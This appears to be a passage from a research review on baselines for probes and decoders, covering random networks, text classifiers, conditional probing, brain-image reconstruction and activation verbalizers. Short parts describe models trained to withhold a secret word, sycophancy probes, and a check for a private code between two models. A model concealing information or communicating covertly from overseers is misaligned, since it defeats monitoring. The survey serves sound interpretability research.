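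Recent papers on whole prompts instead combine shuffled labels with a test of the text itself. *Excess Separability* (2026) compares two sets of questions for signs that a model saw a benchmark's questions during training. It requires a probe to beat both randomized labels and the strongest classifier that anyone can build from surface differences between the sets. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* uses shuffled labels, a classifier based on the words of the text, and a probe on hidden states compressed to 64 numbers by a random projection. It rightly calls the last a test of compression, not a chance baseline, because the 64 numbers can still contain much of the original information.

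*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, by contrast, uses probes that cannot memorize the prompts they are scored on. Each probe is fixed beforehand as the difference between two average hidden states from a separate set of texts. As controls, the study randomizes the labels and, separately, replaces the probe's direction with random ones. It compares the real score with both the average and the spread of each control's scores, because the two controls differ more in spread than in average.

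## Untrained networks and the input text as baselines

A probe can outperform shuffled-label and control-task baselines by using information that was already in the input. Suppose a probe classifies film reviews as favourable or unfavourable from a model's hidden states. With shuffled labels its accuracy falls to chance, and no review occurs twice, so it cannot have memorized them. But reviews containing "awful" are mostly unfavourable, and a probe can learn this from any hidden state that preserves the words. To find out whether the trained network contributed anything, a researcher has to run the same analysis on a baseline such as the raw input or an untrained copy of the network.

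### Pixels and a model of early vision

Visual neuroscientists have long compared linear decoding from brain activity with linear decoding from an image's pixels. By the data processing inequality, no brain area can hold more information about a picture than the picture itself. So if a linear decoder does better on an area's activity than on the pixels, the brain has changed the format of the information.

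Pixels are a weak baseline, however. In *Why is Real-World Visual Object Recognition Hard?*, Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo (2008) used a stronger one, a crude model of V1. The model has 96 filters, each responding to edges of one orientation and fineness, and no mechanism for recognizing an object when its position, size or orientation changes. They trained linear classifiers on the model's output and tested them on Caltech101, which was then a standard set of photographs in 102 categories.

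| Input to the classifier | 15 training images per category | 30 training images per category |
|---|---|---|
| None (guessing) | under 1% | under 1% |
| Pixels | 16.1% | 17.3% |
| V1-like model | 61% | 67% |

The V1-like model did at least as well as the best published recognition systems. Pinto and colleagues attributed this to regularities in the photographs, since people frame cars in similar ways and backgrounds tend to go with categories. They then rendered images of two categories, cars and planes, and varied the objects' position, size and pose. With enough variation, the V1-like model's accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance, and training on about fifteen times as many images barely helped. A later paper on models of vision, *A High-Throughput Screening Approach*, treats the V1-like model's score as a lower bound on the trivial regularities in a test set.

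Majaj, Hong and colleagues (2015), in *Simple Learned Weighted Sums of Inferior Temporal Neuronal Firing Rates*, applied these baselines to brain recordings. They showed two macaques 5,760 images of 64 objects on random backgrounds, most with varied position, size and pose, and recorded from 168 sites in IT cortex and 128 in V4. They also measured how well 104 people did on 64 recognition tests, some easy and some hard, that used the same images. For each set of signals, they checked whether a linear decoder made more errors on the tests that people found harder.

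One person's scores typically had a rank correlation of 0.93 with everyone's pooled scores. The correlation for a decoder using 128 IT sites was within the range for individual people. Decoders using pixels, the V1-like model or V4 were below that range, and adding more V4 sites did not bring the V4 decoders into it. Low-level image features therefore cannot explain the match between IT and human performance.

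Such comparisons can be unfair, because recordings are noisy and cover few neurons while pixels are noiseless and plentiful. In *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014) took 80 recording sites or model features from each system and added noise to the models to match the recordings. The best artificial networks' precision, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, dropped from above 0.5 to below 0.35. Models of V1 and V2 were near chance both before and after these changes. *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* repeats a comparison of V4, IT and pixels with all three reduced to 88 dimensions. Language models don't have the noise problem, but a baseline for them still needs a comparable number of features and the same training examples.

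### A dead salmon and a hundred random networks

A researcher can make an untrained copy of a language model in seconds by resetting its weights, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses such copies in a significance test. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found voxels whose signals significantly predicted the emotional situations, but the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of tests. In a hypothetical scan of 10,000 voxels with a threshold of 0.001, about ten would pass by chance.

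The paper demonstrates this mistake by passing 300 film-review sentences through a BERT with random weights and finding directions in the hidden states that correlate with sentiment at p < 0.05. Correcting for the number of tests would remove such results, but it would not help when a probe on a random network consistently beats chance by a wide margin. That probe can predict the label, and the mistake is to attribute that accuracy to training.

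The proposed test has three steps:

1. Train a probe on the trained network and record its score, T.
2. Randomize the network's weights, train the same kind of probe on the new hidden states, and record its score. Do this B times.
3. Calculate p = (1 + number of random networks scoring at least T) / (B + 1).

The added ones count the trained network as a member of the group. If training made no difference, the trained network would be equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 networks. With 100 random networks, it would come first one time in 101, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. If four random networks score at least as high as the trained one, p is 5/101, just under 0.05. Twenty random networks are enough to get below 0.05, but only if the trained network scores higher than all of them.

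Testing many layers brings back the salmon's problem. A researcher who tests 12 layers separately and divides the 5% threshold by 12 needs a p-value of at most 0.0042, which 100 random networks can never give. At least 239 would be necessary. A cheaper solution is to compare the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each random network. (This is a calculation from the formula, not a published result.)

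### Sentiment, parts of speech and places

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three experiments with this test. Each used 100 randomized networks and ten-fold cross-validation, in which every example is used once as test data.

For sentiment, the researchers averaged BERT's hidden states over each of 1,000 film-review sentences and trained a linear probe at every layer. Probes on the trained layers all beat guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks, although the gap widened in later layers. This is probably because averaging a random network's hidden states roughly preserves which words a text contains, and words like "awful" are enough for a fair score.

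The part-of-speech probes were trained on individual words from 500 sentences. Probes on the middle layers were the most accurate, as in earlier studies, and only they did significantly better than probes on random networks. Their lead over the random networks was much smaller than their lead over always guessing the most common tag. A random network gives a word an arbitrary vector, but much the same one each time, so a probe can learn the word's usual tag. Hewitt and Liang measured this kind of memorization with control tasks.

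The third experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160M. This time the researchers kept the trained token embeddings and randomized only the blocks above them. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, far better than guessing. Random blocks lowered this to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained model's last layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the random ones, and the paper concludes that the model learns to encode more spatial information than its embeddings provide.

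That conclusion needs a second comparison. The random blocks make location harder to read, so trained blocks could beat 0.38 just by passing the embeddings' information along intact. To show that the trained blocks made location easier to read, the model also has to beat the embeddings' 0.45. A gain of 25 standard deviations doesn't show this, because the random networks' scores may vary very little. If their standard deviation were 0.002, a gain of 25 standard deviations would raise R² by only 0.05, from 0.38 to 0.43.

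What the baseline tests also depends on which weights are randomized. Pythia's embeddings were learned in training, so the 0.45 that this baseline attributes to the input is partly due to training. Resetting all the weights, as in the BERT experiments, tests what training as a whole contributed, while keeping the embeddings tests what the blocks contributed.

The paper lists other possible comparisons, including resetting a single block, using a partly trained checkpoint, and rotating the hidden states at random. Rotation is useful for testing claims about single entries of the hidden state, but not for testing an ordinary linear probe, because the probe's weights can rotate to match and its score stays the same.

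Larger models also score above chance without training. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches models of 4 to 7 billion parameters for interpretable features and scores the features on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The trained models score 0.76 to 0.84, and randomly initialized copies score 0.60 to 0.68. The paper attributes the copies' scores to similarities among the input embeddings that survive the random layers.

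He and colleagues, who tracked probes through Pythia's training, also used the untrained network as a control, to show what a probe can decode before training begins. This matters for tasks like one of theirs, which asks which of two numbers is greater. A linear probe could solve much of that task by itself if the hidden state identifies both numbers and their order. It would only have to learn a weight for each number that grows with its size, and then compare the two. (This explanation is an inference, not a published result.)

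### A tie is not an absence

Comparing a trained network with a random one tests only what training added. A trained network that does worse may still contain the information. The random network usually contains it too, since Nikolaou and colleagues proved that even an untrained decoder-only model's hidden state determines the prompt. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that the BERT layers that failed its test still contain part-of-speech information, because much of it is easy to read from the words and survives a pass through random layers.

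The comparison can also miss something that training added. Suppose probes on a trained and a random network both judge 80% of reviews correctly. The first might succeed on "not bad at all" and fail on some plain reviews, while the second does the reverse, so their accuracy is equal even though the hidden states are quite different. A small dataset makes this worse, because a real improvement of two or three percentage points can be indistinguishable from the variation among random networks.

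A better test would use a variable that the word alone doesn't determine, such as whether "record" is a noun or a verb. A probe on a random network might still do better than chance, because the network's attention blocks mix in the surrounding words, but it couldn't succeed by learning one tag for each word.

### Classifiers that see only the text

A text classifier takes less compute than a hundred random networks, and its errors are easier to understand. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tests four of them as possible baselines for a probe that detects unsafe prompts. One counts single words, another adds pairs of neighbouring words, a third counts sequences of three to five characters, and the last uses only the prompt's length. The counts are weighted by TF-IDF, which gives more weight to words or sequences that occur in few prompts.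 A linear classifier takes the weighted counts as input, as a probe takes a hidden state. The character classifier was the strongest of the four and became the baseline.

*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Its probes identify which of ten emotions a text describes.

| Input to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hidden states, with shuffled training labels | 10.6% |
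| Word counts | 54.6% |
| Token embeddings | 54.5% |
| Hidden states at layer 11 | 63.6% |

Layer 11 has an advantage of 53 points over shuffled labels and 9 points over word counts. Both figures are correct, but only the second is evidence about the model's processing. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) follows this principle by reporting each probe's best accuracy minus that of the strongest baseline. This difference slightly overstates the probe's advantage if the researcher chose the best layer on the test data.

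Probes sometimes outperform a text baseline by only a tiny margin. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a word-count classifier detected sycophantic answers to factual questions with an AUROC of 0.97 for Gemma and 0.88 for Llama. Across factual and opinion questions, probes on the hidden states did better by 0.01 to 0.03 for Gemma and by 0.03 to 0.08 for Llama. A model computes its hidden states from the text, so the paper's inference that Llama's contain information "beyond what is present in the text" cannot be literally true. The probes could read information from the hidden states that the word-count classifier could not extract from the text.

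Word counts should do worst where meaning depends on how words combine. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.83 for sentiment from words and pairs of words, compared with 0.97 for a method that uses hidden states, and gives "not bad" as an example of what word counts miss. A baseline can be too weak if it has too few labelled examples. In the same paper, the text classifier for toxicity scored 0.836 with 500 labelled examples and 0.904 with about 5,000. A researcher who gave the baseline fewer examples than the probe would overstate what the hidden states add.

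Some papers also use a different kind of baseline, sentence embeddings, which are vectors from a separate language model trained to represent whole texts. If these predict a property as well as the probe does, the property is also easy to read from another trained network, but this is not evidence that the first network leaves it in the wording.

Researchers can also build a test on which the shortcuts mislead, as Pinto and colleagues did with cars and planes. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to predict which capabilities a request calls for, then tested them on 220 requests with misleading surface cues. The probes were right about the targeted capability 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for the stronger text baselines, including sentence embeddings. This is better evidence than the same margin on ordinary requests, because relying on wording should lower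 accuracy on this test.

### Three conclusions that a baseline changed

Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, probed a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, to distinguish prompts that call for reasoning from prompts that call for factual recall. In a first comparison of mathematics problems with trivia questions, prompt length alone predicted the category with about 96.5% accuracy. Nabi then drew 400 prompts of similar length from four datasets, and the accuracy from length alone fell to 65%. The probe classified 99.75% of these prompts correctly, and a probe trained on random labels performed at chance.

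A word-count classifier reached 96% accuracy, so the result is weaker evidence that the model distinguishes reasoning from recall than those controls alone would suggest. Out of 400 prompts, the probe misclassified one and the word-count classifier misclassified sixteen, so the evidence for anything beyond vocabulary is a difference of fifteen prompts. Nabi therefore limits the claim to the groups of tasks in the study.

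*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* probes five models for factors such as whether a person in a story acted intentionally. The probes beat a shuffled-label baseline in all five models, but they beat a word-count classifier across most layers only in the three larger models, which have 4 to 8 billion parameters. For the two smaller models, which have 1 to 1.5 billion, the wording of the stories may explain most of the probes' score.

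A baseline is also an estimate and has its own error. *Excess Separability*, which looks for evidence that benchmark questions were in a model's training data, compares the curve of probe accuracy across layers with a baseline curve for texts with a similar degree of surface difference. One test gave p = 0.0075. When the author re-estimated the baseline with different random splits of the data, it varied more than the chance distribution used for the test. Including this variation raised p to 0.0745, and the paper draws no conclusion about contamination from the result. A reported margin of two or three points over a text classifier needs the same check of how much the classifier's score varies.

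### What the hidden states add to the baseline

Subtracting a baseline's score can also hide a real contribution. Suppose that 90 of every 100 words have their usual part of speech, and that a probe on word embeddings gets exactly those 90 right. A later layer has lost the words' identities but marks the other 10 words and their correct tags. Alone, a probe on this layer gets those 10 right and guesses the rest, for a total of perhaps 28. The difference is −62 points, although the layer knows precisely what the embeddings miss. (The figures are invented.)

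Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by giving the probe both inputs. If B is the baseline and R the hidden state, they calculate

score of a probe on [B, R] − score of a probe on [B, 0],

where the zeros fill the place of the missing hidden state. In the example this gives 100 − 90 = 10 points. With cross-entropy loss as the score, the difference estimates the conditional version of Xu and colleagues' usable information,

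I_V(R → T | B) = H_V(T | B) − H_V(T | B, R),

for a variable T and a family of decoders V. The hidden state gets no credit for repeating the baseline and no penalty for lacking what the baseline already has. Pimentel and colleagues' "gain", by contrast, is a plain difference between two probes, as Hewitt and colleagues point out.

They tested the method on ELMo, with linear probes and ELMo's own word embeddings as the baseline.

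| Property | Plain difference, first layer | Plain difference, second layer | Conditional, first layer | Conditional, second layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

*All values are in bits.*

Hewitt and Liang suspected that ELMo's first layer does better on parts of speech partly because a probe can identify words from it more easily. Conditional probing supports this, as it reduces the first layer's lead from 0.04 bits to 0.02. In RoBERTa, simply subtracting the baseline's score suggests that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. Conditional probing shows that the information lost is mostly what the embeddings already provide, and that the information that depends on context lasts much deeper into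 the network. The results for named entities and sentiment are the same with either method.

In theory, the conditional figure cannot be lower than the plain difference, because a probe can ignore the extra input. For sentiment in ELMo's first layer it is 0.01 bits lower, which gives some idea of the probes' error.

A positive result needs some care too. Like the uninformative voxel in the two-voxel example, a hidden state could improve a noisy baseline just by cancelling its noise, without making the property readable by itself. The baseline also need not be an embedding. For a property of whole prompts, a researcher could join the hidden state to the word counts and ask what it adds to them, which would have been a more direct test of the sycophancy probes than comparing two separate scores. (Both points are inferences, not published results.)

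| Baseline | Explanation excluded if the hidden states do better | Explanation still open |
|---|---|---|
| Most common label | The probe learned only how often each label occurs | Any cue in the input |
| Text length | Long and short texts have different labels | Vocabulary and format |
| Word or character counts | The words in the text give the answer away | Word order and combinations of words |
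| Token embedding | The word itself gives the answer away | Cues in the surrounding words |
| Pixels or a V1-like model | Low-level features of the image are enough | Regularities that a better simple model would find |
| Trained embeddings with random blocks | Mixing the embeddings at random is enough | The trained blocks only preserved what the embeddings offered |
| Fully randomized network | The architecture and the probe are enough without training | Training improved only the embeddings |
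| Conditional probing | The hidden states only repeat the baseline | The hidden states only cancel noise in the baseline |

*The last column is an inference, not a published classification.*

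## Knowledge the decoder brings with it

Most of the probes described so far learned everything from labelled examples. Cover's count and Hewitt and Liang's control tasks concern how well such a probe can fit new labels. Many newer decoders also contain a large model already trained on millions of pictures or texts. This model can add correct details that are missing from the activity. Testing on held-out data does not reveal these additions, because the model's general knowledge applies to new examples as well as old ones.

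Control tasks don't reveal it either. Suppose a pretrained decoder names the currency of a country with 80% accuracy and has no further training. If a researcher gives each country a random currency, the decoder's accuracy falls to nearly zero, and its selectivity is close to 80 points. That would normally suggest that the answers came from the activity, but the decoder may have recognized only the country and known the currency already. (The example is an inference from how selectivity works, not a published result.)

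### Pictures from brain scans

When neuroscientists reconstruct the pictures that people are looking at from brain activity, they often restrict the decoder to natural-looking images to make the reconstructions look better, as Kriegeskorte and Douglas explain. This restriction, called a *prior*, can be a set of real photographs or a generative model trained on them. The reconstruction then combines information from the brain and the prior, so a detailed reconstruction doesn't show that the brain region encodes all the detail.

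Suppose that activity in some region reveals that a person is looking at a banana, but carries no information about its colour. A decoder with a good prior will draw a yellow banana. If 95% of the bananas in the test photographs are yellow, it will get the colour right 95% of the time. Only a test with bananas of unusual colours would show that the colour came from the prior. (The numbers are invented.)

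Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, ran tests of this kind on two methods that had produced realistic pictures from fMRI. Both methods first translate the scan into the features of CLIP, a model that represents pictures and captions as comparable vectors. A diffusion model then generates a picture from those features. The methods worked well on the Natural Scenes Dataset, for which they had been developed. They did much worse on a second dataset, whose test pictures show different kinds of objects from its training pictures, and produced realistic scenes even when the person had seen a simple geometric shape. An older method without text features reconstructed the shapes faithfully from the same scans, so the scans contained information about the shapes that the newer methods had lost.

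The researchers then permuted each voxel's values independently across the test pictures. Unlike a trial shuffle within each condition, this removes all information about the picture from the scans. They generated five images for each test picture and kept the one most similar to the original, as one of the earlier studies had done. Some of the selected images were convincing matches.

Choosing the best of five puts information about the picture back in, because the researcher needs the original to make the choice. It also helps that there was little variety to match. The training and test pictures fell into the same 40 or so clusters, such as airplanes, giraffes and tennis. If a generator chose among 40 equally common clusters at random, at least one of five images would come from the right cluster about 12% of the time. Among 1,000 test pictures that would give about 120 matches, more than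 enough to fill a figure. (This is a calculation, not a published result.)

The translation step has a prior of its own, which comes from its training examples. For a linear regression, Shirakawa and colleagues show that the predicted features are always

ŷ = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + m_N y_N,

where y₁ to y_N are the features of the N training pictures and the weights m₁ to m_N depend on the scan. The decoder can only mix features it was trained on. If the training pictures form two tight clusters, and the features are measured from their overall mean, every prediction lies close to the line through the clusters' centres, whatever the person saw. Shirakawa and colleagues call this "output dimension collapse". In their simulations, more data of the same kind did not fix it, but more clusters did. The number of clusters needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of feature dimensions.

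A decoder trained without a whole cluster of pictures, such as all the skiing pictures, often identified none of that cluster's test pictures correctly, although guessing among the 40 clusters would succeed 2.5% of the time. In another test, the predicted features had to be closer to those of the real picture than to those of any of 8,859 training pictures. CLIP features almost never passed, while the older method's features did moderately well.

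A common and much easier test compares the real picture with a single alternative. Suppose the test pictures fall into k equally large categories, and a decoder recovers only the category. It guesses when both pictures come from the same category, and is right with probability q when they do not. Its accuracy is then

0.5/k + (1 − 1/k)q.

With q = 1, this is 75% for two categories and almost 99% for 40, although the decoder cannot distinguish one giraffe picture from another.

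Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, express the general problem as a likelihood ratio: the probability that an output looks convincing when it reflects the brain activity, divided by the probability that it looks convincing when it does not. With a good image generator, illustrative values might be 0.95 and 0.90. The ratio is then 1.06, so a realistic picture is almost no evidence that the output reflects the brain activity. Improving the picture's appearance does not help, because it raises both probabilities. If the test is instead to pick the real picture out of 100 well-chosen candidates, the probabilities of passing might be 0.9 and 0.01, for a ratio of 90.

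Selecting the best of several attempts raises the second probability further. In another of their examples, an output that doesn't reflect the activity has a 1 in 50 chance of looking convincing, so the likelihood ratio for a single attempt is 0.9/0.02 = 45. If a researcher makes 20 independent attempts and reports the best, the chance that at least one such output looks convincing is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, and the ratio falls to 2.7.

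### Sentences from noise

Decoders that turn brain activity into text can draw on a language model's knowledge of which words usually follow one another. In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024) measured how much of the output this knowledge could explain. They used electroencephalography (EEG) recordings, which measure voltages on the scalp, from people reading film reviews and Wikipedia articles. For each word, the decoder received 840 numbers summarizing the signal while the reader looked at that word. A trained encoder passed these to BART, a pretrained language model, which wrote the sentence. No sentence appeared in both the training and test sets.

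Earlier studies had scored such decoders with *teacher forcing*. When the decoder predicts the fifth word, it receives the real first four words, even if it predicted them wrongly. Jo and colleagues scored the decoder with and without teacher forcing, and replaced the EEG with random numbers in training, in testing, or in both.

| Training input | Test input | With teacher forcing | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
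| EEG | EEG | 39.3 | 13.7 |
| EEG | Noise | 39.3 | 13.9 |
| Noise | EEG | 39.7 | 14.1 |
| Noise | Noise | 39.7 | 14.2 |

*Scores are BLEU-1, roughly the percentage of output words that also occur in the real sentence.*

Teacher forcing almost tripled the score, and the decoder trained and tested on noise did slightly better than the one trained and tested on EEG. Without teacher forcing, the output was fluent but wrong. For a lukewarm film review, the EEG-trained decoder wrote "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946." With teacher forcing, both decoders produced the same sentence for this review, word for word.

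Another language model, T5, may have drawn a little information from the EEG. After training on EEG, it scored 16.6 on EEG and 15.4 on noise without teacher forcing, with a similar gap on a second set of recordings. But T5 trained and tested on noise scored 15.5 and 16.3 on the two sets, so EEG raised the score by at most about a point.

Training a new decoder on noise shows what score it can reach without any brain activity. Giving noise to a decoder trained on EEG shows whether that decoder relies on its input, but the result can mislead if the decoder does badly only because the noise looks unlike any recording. (This distinction is an inference from the design.) Despite these results, *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026) reports that several representative systems still depend on teacher forcing in their evaluations.

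Real activity from another trial is often a better control than noise, because it has the usual properties of a recording but not the link to the right answer. Marin-Llobet, Hakim and colleagues (2026) used this control in *Can neurons speak?* to test a decoder that describes what a mouse is seeing. They trained a network to convert spikes from the mouse's brain into the 576 vectors that a language model for images normally receives from its image encoder. The language model, which had no training on neural data, then wrote a caption. For 18 photographs left out of training, the captions had an average similarity of 0.282 to the correct descriptions and 0.222 to descriptions of the wrong photographs. The difference is small but statistically significant, and the language model's tendency to write plausible captions cannot explain it.

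Most of the apparent gain over "word salad" in their film test comes from writing a sensible caption at all. Captions for a scene left out of training had a similarity of 0.367 to the correct descriptions, compared with 0.020 for word salad, but a random caption scores about 0.28 elsewhere in the paper. In a harder test, with only the first 200 of 900 frames used for training, the captions scored 0.170. That is well above word salad, but it is below the random caption if random captions score about the same on those frames.

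### How a verbalizer receives a hidden state

A verbalizer works in much the same way, but it decodes another language model's hidden states instead of spikes. A researcher runs the *target* model on a prompt and saves one or more hidden states. The verbalizer then receives a second prompt with a question, such as "What is this person's favourite food?", and placeholder tokens. The researcher inserts the saved states at the placeholders, and the verbalizer writes an answer.

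The methods differ in what they insert and whether they train the verbalizer. Patchscopes replaces a placeholder's hidden state with a saved one and requires no training if both models are the same. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) inserts the states of all the prompt's tokens, and trains the verbalizer on questions and answers about such states. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, add each saved state v to the placeholder's own state h after the second layer:

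h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖,

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. If h is (3, 4) and v is (0, 50), then h has length 5, and the result is (3, 4) + (0, 5) = (3, 9). The rescaling keeps unusually long vectors from overwhelming the verbalizer. It also discards the saved state's length, so a verbalizer of this kind cannot report anything that only the length encodes.

### The same score without the hidden states

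Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, asked whether verbalizers report anything about the target model that its input text does not reveal. They used six sets of factual questions from earlier evaluations, such as which currency a country uses, which sport an athlete plays and which constellation a star belongs to. The target and the verbalizer were copies of the same model. For comparison, they gave an ordinary copy of that model the original text and the question, but no hidden states.

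| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Trained verbalizer (LIT) | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Untrained verbalizer (Patchscopes) | 0.38 | 0.27 |

*Average share of correct answers over the six sets of questions.*

Even the untrained verbalizer's score is generous, because the verbalizer gave one answer per layer and was marked correct if any of them was right. With a single attempt on Llama, it scored between 0.06 and 0.16 on the six sets. The trained verbalizer's average also hides some differences. On Llama, it did significantly better than the text-only model on athletes' sports and positions, but significantly worse on foods' countries of origin.

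Despite the equal averages, the trained verbalizer must get at least the name of the country or athlete from the hidden states, because it isn't given the original text. It could then read from them an answer that the target has computed, or supply the answer from its own knowledge. These questions can't distinguish the two possibilities, because both models have learned the same facts.

Li and colleagues tested the second possibility by separating the two steps. They trained a language model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its hidden states at layer 15, then gave only the reconstructed text to an ordinary copy of Llama and asked the same questions. With the states of all tokens, reconstruction followed by answering averaged 0.64, compared with 0.61 for the trained verbalizer at the same layer. With a single token's state, answers based on the best reconstruction model's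 text averaged 0.31, compared with 0.10 for an untrained verbalizer with one attempt.

Nikolaou and colleagues had proved that hidden states identify the prompt in principle. Here a learned model recovered enough of the prompt from them to answer the questions roughly as well as a verbalizer does. Text recovery is therefore enough to explain the verbalizer's score, but the result does not show that the verbalizer works this way internally.

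### When the two models know different facts

A more decisive test needs facts that the target knows and the verbalizer does not. Li and colleagues made up people with a home country and favourite food, drink, music, sport and board game, and trained the target, but not the verbalizer, on their biographies. The prompt mentioned only a person's name, so neither the prompt nor the verbalizer's training contained the answer. In one dataset the attributes fitted the names, so that someone with an Italian name, for example, came from Italy. In a second the attributes were shuffled among the people, and in a third both the people and the attributes were fictional.

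| Dataset | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the names | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled attributes | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Invented attributes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

*Llama 3.1 8B; averages over the six attributes.*

The trained verbalizer did fairly well when it could guess from the name. It got almost nothing right when the facts were shuffled so that guessing no longer worked, even though the target had learned the shuffled facts too. The verbalizers' answers then matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones, which is strong evidence that they recovered the name and guessed. Patchscopes' remaining successes were mostly in sports and board games, where there are few plausible answers and it has many attempts.

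The zeros for invented attributes are weaker evidence than they look. To succeed, a verbalizer would have had to write out a made-up word that it had never seen. Shuffled attributes are the fairer test, because the answers are ordinary words and only the link to the person is new. (This is an inference from the design.)

Li and colleagues also tested the reverse case by training the verbalizer on invented facts about 200 people and applying it to a target model that had never learned them.

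| Who has learned the facts | Patchscopes | LIT | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target and verbalizer | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Verbalizer only | 0.37 | 0.27 | — |

*Averages over the six attributes.*

The verbalizers did as well when the target held none of the facts as when it held all of them. Li and colleagues write that a faithful verbalizer should score 0 when the target holds none. That is too strict, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, and a verbalizer that had learned the list could guess right about a tenth of the time. Patchscopes, with its many attempts, could do much better. But the comparison between the two cases does not depend on how often guesses are right, and it gives no sign that either verbalizer used the target's knowledge.

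Li and colleagues used models of about 8 billion parameters and mostly questions with one right answer, so the failure of the verbalizers they tested does not show that all verbalizers must fail.

### Verbalizers that find what the text leaves out

Karvonen and colleagues responded to Li's group with a verbalizer trained on a wider range of tasks, which they call an *activation oracle*. They trained it on about a million examples to answer questions about a model's instructions, make yes-or-no judgements about texts, and predict the words just before or after the tokens whose states it received. All the training used hidden states from the original model only. They then applied the oracle to copies of the model that had learned new facts, which the oracle had therefore never encountered.

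On their own version of the shuffled biographies, with 100 people, accuracy on the open models rose from about 5% for an untrained verbalizer to about 14% for the full oracle. On Claude Haiku 3.5 it was 35%. These scores are low, but the highest achievable score is unknown. The altered models answered over 80% of open-ended questions about the people correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts, so their hidden states may not encode the facts reliably. In earlier work by Li's group on a related dataset, linear probes reached only 25%.

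A second test used 20 models, each trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. When asked for the word directly, the models gave replies that did not reveal it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time from the models' hidden states in these conversations, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Guessing from an ordinary prior over words would almost never produce the right one.

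Questions about a prompt's text are easy to write but reward a verbalizer for reconstructing the text. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) therefore changed the training questions. They had one language model split another's written reasoning in two and ask about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the words of the first part, but plausibly answerable from the hidden states for that part. This change raised the score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. Further changes raised it to 0.435.

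They also compared oracles with a model that reads the full text. Asked why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, Karvonen and colleagues' original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with the hidden state of one token, and 2.10 with those of the last 50. The second score was higher than the text-only model's. Li and colleagues had asked for this comparison, and the result shows that the number of hidden states can determine whether an oracle outperforms a text-only model. On some narrower tasks, oracles never outperformed a simple linear probe, even with extra training.

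Verbalizers also make things up. Karvonen and colleagues note that their oracle often guesses wrongly and gives no sign of doubt. Bauer and colleagues found that repeating a question helps. In a secret-word test, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When they took ten answers and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed, 94.3% of the remaining answers were right, though only 19.4% of cases remained. Agreement is a good filter here because the verbalizer's general knowledge favours no particular secret word. It should work less well for the shuffled biographies, where a verbalizer could give the same wrong guess from a person's name every time. (This last point is an inference.)

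### Describing a hidden state well enough to rebuild it

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train a verbalizer without questions or answers. It receives one hidden state and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. A second model reads only the description and tries to rebuild the hidden state. Training rewards the verbalizer when the rebuilt state is close to the original. The researchers measure success as

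1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean state),

which is 0 for always guessing the mean and 1 for perfect reconstruction. Their verbalizers reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This reward encourages the verbalizer to include what the hidden state contains, but it doesn't discourage false details, because the second model can learn to disregard them. The verbalizers made false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which training did not reduce. Their descriptions were more reliable on general themes than on specifics. For example, a description of a text about Korean historical records named a historical source that the text never mentioned. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were more often true. Deleting true claims also harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but this effect was too noisy to show whether a single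 claim was true.

The two models could also have developed a private code, in which the description's wording carries information that a human reader would miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. Each change reduced the score only slightly, so the second model mostly relies on the meaning. The descriptions sometimes quoted the input, but many inputs were too long to be quoted in full. The researchers acknowledge that a model given the full text would probably do well on their main evaluations, which therefore track progress during training but don't show that the hidden states were needed.

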